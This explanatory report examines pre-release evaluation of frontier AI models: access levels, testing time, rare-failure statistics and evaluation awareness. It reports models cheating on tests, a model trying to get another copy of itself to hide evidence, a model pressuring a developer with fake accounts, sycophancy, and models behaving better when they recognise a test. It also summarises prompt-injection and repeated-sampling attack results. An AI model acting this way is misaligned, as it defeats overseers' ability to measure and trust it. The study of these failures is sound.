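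Adding staff can make up for only some of the missing time. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed team size, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A bigger team could run more tests at once in a given week. But testers can't fix a faulty task until someone has run it and noticed the fault, and they have to run it again after fixing it.

Time is also only one of three things that evaluators need from a developer. The others are access to the model and information about it. Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, which they call AL1, AL2 and AL3:

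| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training | AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of each possible next word | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal activity and custom training methods |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary of the developer's own test results, details of safeguards | AL1, plus a detailed account of the developer's test methods and the model's settings | AL2, plus full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
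| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum for leading models under the EU's code. The one-week windows for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were too short to meet AL1's time requirement, while METR's four weeks with GPT-5 roughly met it. No leading developer appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, though Charnock and colleagues worked from public information and may have missed private arrangements. They think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

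Better access can partly compensate for a short testing period. If evaluators can see the probability a model gives to each possible next word, they need fewer repeated runs to get a stable estimate. But they also need time to use the extra access. If a developer hands over hundreds of pages of internal results four days before launch, evaluators can make little use of them.

### Limits besides time

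Testers can't always make full use of the time they have. Several organisations may share one connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on requests. According to Axios, they quickly reach the cap and can't finish large evaluations before the launch. Ten days with a low cap may produce less evidence than five days of unrestricted use.

Computing is expensive too, especially for tests in which a model works on its own for hours. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each attempt at a task. One attempt at each of the 170 tasks in its suite could use as many as 5.4 billion tokens. METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. A lower limit could have saved most of the expense, but METR had to run the longer attempts to learn that.

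Harder tests can cost more to build. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a tougher cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One hundred flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million.

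Most external evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. They can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which ones they choose. Charnock and colleagues point out that some faults, including biases hidden in a model's internal representations, are very hard to detect from prompts and answers alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data. Extra weeks of the same testing might not reveal them. Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access, because it could help someone copy the model or defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators could work through controlled connections or on the developer's premises, as auditors in other industries do.

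The model may also change during testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that over 20 business days a developer may alter it so much that the evaluators' version is too different from the one released. Giving testers access later avoids this but leaves them little time. A developer can reduce the problem by opening access early and leaving a few days for testers to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

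Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late for some risks. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's models much earlier in their development. The argument is strong for models that cause harm inside a company or escape from its tests, but weaker for a chatbot that stereotypes people or encourages self-harm, because most of that harm comes from the final version after release.

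### How cheating spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had better access than many external evaluators get. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and provided a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. The access to the model was close to what Charnock and colleagues call AL1, since METR could see what the model wrote but had no reported access to its internal activity.

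METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model's success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a model that completes nearly all the short tasks, that length depends mostly on a small number of long ones.

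GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

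The estimate then depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each choice has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding the answer key. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so it hardly limits the estimate. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

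This problem had grown quickly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes multiplied the estimate for Sol by at least 23. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, it raised the estimate by only about 40%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

METR still judged that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The judgement is plausible, but it rests on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own test, the most independent part of the evidence, contributed little. The trend is also least useful for detecting a sudden jump, one of the main things pre-release testing should catch.

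METR had focused on capabilities, but it also observed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so easy to see, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught them, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use, sharing the incidents and not training the model to make its written reasoning look better.

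The argument assumes that a model with more dangerous aims would be equally clumsy at hiding them. METR recognised that a later model that showed far fewer faults might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a future test could therefore be reassuring or worrying, and METR thought evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which. It considered this impossible in a traditional evaluation before release.

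More time might have made part of the measurement usable. METR believes that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so it could have changed the wording, closed the loopholes and run the tasks again. But it published its report 13 days before the public release, so the launch date alone doesn't explain why the testing didn't continue. METR also needed longer tasks, because even without cheating, a result of several hundred hours would have been longer than its existing tasks could reliably measure.

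Building such tasks takes longer than any recent testing window. METR has usually set a task's difficulty by timing people on it, so a month-long task takes at least a month to time. Its next major update came in November 2026, almost five months after the report on Sol, and added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. Even then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Evaluators therefore need money and staff between launches to have a suitable test ready for the next window.

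### Evaluators' dependence on developers

External evaluators can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies provide this access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Chan blamed this dependence for short testing windows, restricted access and expensive tests. Evaluators that complain publicly about having only five days risk losing access next time, so the published record may understate how often testers run out of time.

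METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. It does use access and tokens provided by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its capacity is also limited, and a longer testing period helps only if an evaluator is free to use it. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

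Evaluators also rely on what developers tell them. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assumed that OpenAI hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI gave assurances on both points, but METR didn't verify them independently. A false assurance could have misled METR no matter how long it tested the model.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any of the report's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

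In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six Apollo staff at OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such assessments continuous, so that they don't depend on a few days before each launch.

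Developers can still control what the public learns when they give evaluators deeper access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

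## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of revealing a fault that affects one response in 100,000. In a product that gives 10 million answers a day, the same fault would appear about 100 times a day. Developers can use basic probability to calculate how many tests they need to find such a fault, which helps to show how much they can achieve in a given testing period.

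### The rule of three

Suppose a fault occurs with probability *p* in each response, and the result of one test has no effect on the next. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a tester needs this probability to fall to 0.05, which happens when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is close to −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* tests. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses therefore takes about 300,000 tests. With 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing it is 63%.

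By the same calculation, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one response in 333.

Measuring how often a fault occurs takes far more tests than finding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a tester needs about 10 million samples to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a repaired version halves that rate, a tester needs about 4.7 million responses from each of the old and new versions.

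### From test counts to days

The table shows how long each number of tests would take if a tester sent 60 prompts a minute to a chatbot, or kept 20 agents running around the clock on eight-hour tasks.

| The fault occurs once in | Tests needed | Chatbot prompts | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 50 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 1.4 years |
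| 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days | 14 years |
| 1 million | 3 million | 35 days | 137 years |

One thousand agent runs would take about 17 days, and even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. In five days, the tester could probably find a chatbot fault that occurs once in 144,000 responses, but an agent fault only if it occurs at least once in 100 runs. In four weeks, the period considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code, the tester could probably find faults that occur once in about 800,000 chatbot responses or once in 560 agent runs.

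Testing for 5.6 times as long finds faults that are only 5.6 times as rare, so no delay a developer is likely to accept would reveal a fault that occurs once in a billion responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports this limit in OpenAI's method, which had a detection threshold of about 0.003%. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

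Testers may be much faster or slower than the table assumes. A developer with thousands of chips can send far more than 60 prompts a minute, while evaluators who share a capped connection may manage fewer. Eight hours is a long but realistic run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives eight hours as the upper limit in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

Repairs and manual checks also slow testing, and more computers would do little to speed them up. METR makes six attempts at each task in its time-horizon tests, about 1,000 runs in all, and estimates that these should take about a day in theory. In practice, the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

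### Why short windows hurt long agent tasks most

Each step of an eight-hour run depends on the ones before it, so a tester can't split the run among many computers as they could 300,000 chatbot prompts. A five-day window leaves room for at most 15 such runs one after another. If a tester finds a fault on the fourth day, there is time to repeat the run only a few times after a repair.

Running more agents at once helps, but it costs money. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes 20 software projects on which agents work for hours, using an average of 27 million tokens per run and as many as 877 million. A single run can cost hundreds of dollars. One or two attempts at each project are too few to tell similar systems apart, and five attempts at all 20 cost tens of thousands of dollars. If each run costs $200, the 3,000 runs needed to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would cost $600,000.

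Stopping each test run early to save time can distort the results. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave models three hours for each of 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 36, all but two of them in the first hour. Two Chinese models, Hunyuan hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved many of their tasks later, so a one-hour limit would have moved hy4 from fourth place to ninth and DeepSeek from eighth to 13th. Shorter runs would also miss faults that appear late, such as an agent breaking a rule only after several honest attempts have failed.

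Long runs make rare failures easier to find because each run contains many chances for something to go wrong. If every step has a one in 10,000 chance of failure and a run has 100 steps, about 1% of runs will fail, and 300 runs will probably be enough to find the fault. But most steps may be harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a 22-minute run with 98 actions. Only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Counting all 98 actions as safety tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

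### Failures that cluster

The 3/*p* rule assumes that each test is drawn independently from the situations users will encounter. Repeating a task adds less information than testing a new one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Six attempts at such a task add little more than one. If every task always gave the same result, METR's 1,000 or so runs would count as only about 170 tests, and seeing no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.8% instead of 0.3%.

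Failures can also depend on small details of the prompt. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make roughly 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A question set without that fraction would miss those errors, however often the tester repeated it.

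Clustering makes random testing less reliable, but it also allows a better search. Kim and colleagues sampled some versions, found which details went with errors, sampled more heavily around them and repeated the process. They then gave less weight to results from versions the search had made more likely to come up, so that the final figure still described the full set. This method, called importance sampling, reached the same precision as random sampling with up to 156 times fewer answers, although in another case the reduction was only about fourfold.

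The method has to find some errors before it can concentrate on them, and Kim and colleagues left out problems on which a model almost never failed. A maths problem also has a clear set of variations and one correct answer, while nobody has a similar list of all the ways a distressed person might describe self-harm.

### Users who keep trying

Some users look for failures on purpose, and they can repeat a request many times. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one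 harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Changing the wording had an even larger effect on some requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no tricks to get around the safety training. When they asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. One paraphrase raised it to 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording, even 300,000 times, would probably have seen no harmful answers and missed the risk to users who chose that paraphrase.

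Repeated attempts can succeed less often than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some targets were easy to attack while others resisted almost every attempt. Even so, the 63% rate is far higher than the 4.7% that a test with one attempt would show.

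A test result with no failures applies only to the conditions tested. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. By the rule of three, the success rate there was probably below 1.5%. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

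The attackers' skill matters too. In a separate experiment, about 6,000 prompt-injection attempts all failed. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who had already tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and advised against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage.

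### Mistakes in grading

Nobody can read 300,000 responses in a few days, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. If the grader catches only 80% of real failures, the tester needs 375,000 responses instead of 300,000 to have the same chance of detecting one. False alarms are a bigger problem. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses appears about three times in 300,000. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 adds about 300 false alarms, and a person who spends five minutes on each needs 25 hours to find the three real failures.

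Grading errors could also inflate the results of repeated sampling. If a grader wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, then 63% of harmless requests will have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 attempts. Such errors probably don't explain most of the 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. But errors could explain part of the 74%, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes.

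Agents' own reports can't replace a grader. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 92% of agents' messages declaring a task complete came from runs that never passed the final check.

### Forecasting from the highest-risk prompts

A tester can learn more from each prompt by estimating its probability of failure than by recording a single pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts than they tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

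Jones and colleagues start with a small sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and estimate the chance that each one produces the harmful behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. In a sample of 1,000, the highest value is a rough estimate for the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest is a rough estimate for the worst in 100. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000.

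In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these rates have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no harmful answers.

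To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. This needs only one pass through the model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

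The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer could treat a high forecast as a warning, but a low one would be weak grounds for a release.

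Looking for one particular sentence also defines harm narrowly, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. This method takes longer, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would take 28 hours at 60 answers a minute, but testing 100,000 prompts the same way would take much longer still.

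Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many prompts as a typical test set contains. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so their forecast accounts for growth in the number of prompts but not for changes in the kind of prompt. Those changes happen in real use because attackers try a new approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model.

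Relying on ten points is another weakness. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a related technique to compare how quickly extremely toxic answers become rarer in two versions of a model. With 2,000 prompts per version, the difference looked large and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. Zhou estimated a different quantity, so the result doesn't refute the forecasts, but it shows that a good fit to a small number of extreme cases can be due to chance.

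### Later methods

Angell and colleagues reduced the sampling needed to estimate the individual probabilities. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version and corrected for the change, a technique called importance sampling. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already found that importance sampling outperformed ordinary sampling on small models.

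Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts, with good results. However, they extrapolated only from about 2,300 prompts to 5,400, a much smaller increase than in Jones and colleagues' work. They also split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most external evaluators don't get. The tests covered single questions and models that don't reason before answering, so they give little guidance on long agent tasks.

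*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures using only prompts and answers. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts that produce the most severe results, creates variations on them and raises the threshold for the next stage. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, five stages correspond to a probability of one in 100,000. The researchers used the method to estimate the risk of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations in some tests.

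This approach suits length because answers can be too long by different amounts, and the search can use those differences to decide where to go next. It has less to guide it when a fault is either present or absent. The prompts also come from an artificial random process, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

Developers also need examples of a rare failure to understand and repair it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that train a model to produce likely examples of a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which collects real examples through ordinary sampling and trains the model on them. A developer can use that baseline only after finding the failure several times.

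## Why test results differ from behaviour in use

On OpenAI's test for harassment, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 24.1% of the prompts. In real ChatGPT conversations, it did so in about 32 of every 100,000 replies, a rate roughly 750 times lower. Both figures, from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, can be right because OpenAI built the test from prompts that had made earlier models fail, and ordinary users rarely write such prompts.

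Testing with more prompts of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 24.1%, but it would not bring that figure closer to the rate in real use. It would also miss any fault that nobody had written a test for, and the results would be misleading if the model detected the test and behaved differently.

### Faults without a test

Developers can write tests only for faults they expect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the model had a new fault that the company calls calculator hacking. It used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this fault, so its existing tests would not have revealed it.

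In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update that was sycophantic. Staff had discussed this risk for some time, but OpenAI had not tested for it before launch.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

Besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

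The fault came from post-training. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

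In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores 6.9 and the honest one 6.8, so training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI's tests before launch gave little sign of trouble. The model generally did well on the fixed question sets, and the small number of users in the A/B trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of launch testing.

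OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a vague unease. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later admitted that the launch was "the wrong call".

The A/B trial was realistic, since real users were having ordinary conversations. It failed because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattery can improve that score. A larger trial would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

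OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Running the same tests for longer would probably have produced more good scores, but spending a week turning the experts' unease into test questions about flattery might have stopped the launch. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, so asking trial users weeks later whether the advice had been good might also have helped, though such a trial would have taken longer than most recent testing windows.

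Besides agreeing to let qualitative evidence block a launch, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other question sets and A/B trials
- give more weight to spot checks
- sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give long-term user satisfaction more weight when using feedback
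- let users choose from several default personalities.

The new tests should make it harder for the same fault to get through again. The spot checks and the alpha phase are more promising for catching an unexpected fault, but only if OpenAI is willing to act on people's impressions when the scores look good.

### Prompts that differ from ordinary use

Even when a developer tests for a fault, the test score can change differently from the fault's rate in real use. The table compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts and in ChatGPT.

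| Fault | Failures in the test, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 real replies, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

In the test, GPT-5.4 seemed to have stopped helping with non-violent crime, but the rate of such help in real use fell by only about 14%. Help with violent crime rose slightly in the test but fell by more than a third in real use. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed the extremism test, so the test results did not predict that extremist replies would become more common in real use. But that increase is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 figure is probably based on only about two replies.

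Difficult prompts are still worth testing because attackers write them deliberately, and a single answer can do great harm if it helps someone build a weapon. But scores on them do not reliably predict whether a new version will be better than the last.

Fault rates in real use also change after launch. For a typical fault, the OpenAI researchers found that the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from new system prompts and other adjustments, and some from changes in what people ask, neither of which a test before launch can account for.

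### How often models recognise a test

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide which came from tests. For every kind of conventional test, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts, and it mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were common signs of a test. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

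A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. Researchers therefore also check its written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. They do this mostly in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its instructions and its developer's intentions when it has a reason not to.

| Measure | Model | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
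|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a transcript as a test when asked | GPT-5.2 | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| States in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | GPT-5.2 | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Considers that it might be in an alignment test | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% | Not given |
| Shows internal signs that recognising a test affected a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Not given |

The 96% figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognising the test had shaped something the model did. Mythos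 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 counts cases where the model merely considers that it might be in a test, while the 43% figure counts cases where that thought is linked to a choice. Neither figure measures whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. Asking one extra question and abandoning a plan to cheat could both count towards the 43%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

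Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when tested is to give it the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The clue was one added line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding it cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

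The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more widely, an obvious honesty test could reveal only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. A developer who relied on these tests would have thought the models less safe than they were.

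Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between their behaviour in tests and in real use. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would otherwise obey.

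The two experiments may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it reveals that there is a test and also hints at its purpose.

Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion, quotes an Anthropic system card on one such experiment. Anthropic weakened an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, and the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Random changes to its internal activity had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the intervention simply damaged the model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research similarly said that a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test.

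Some good behaviour in tests therefore seems to depend on the model recognising that it is being tested, though the size of the effect varies with the model and the task. This dependence makes improvements hard to interpret. During a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Better training would probably help real users too, but an improvement that depends on recognising the test might not.

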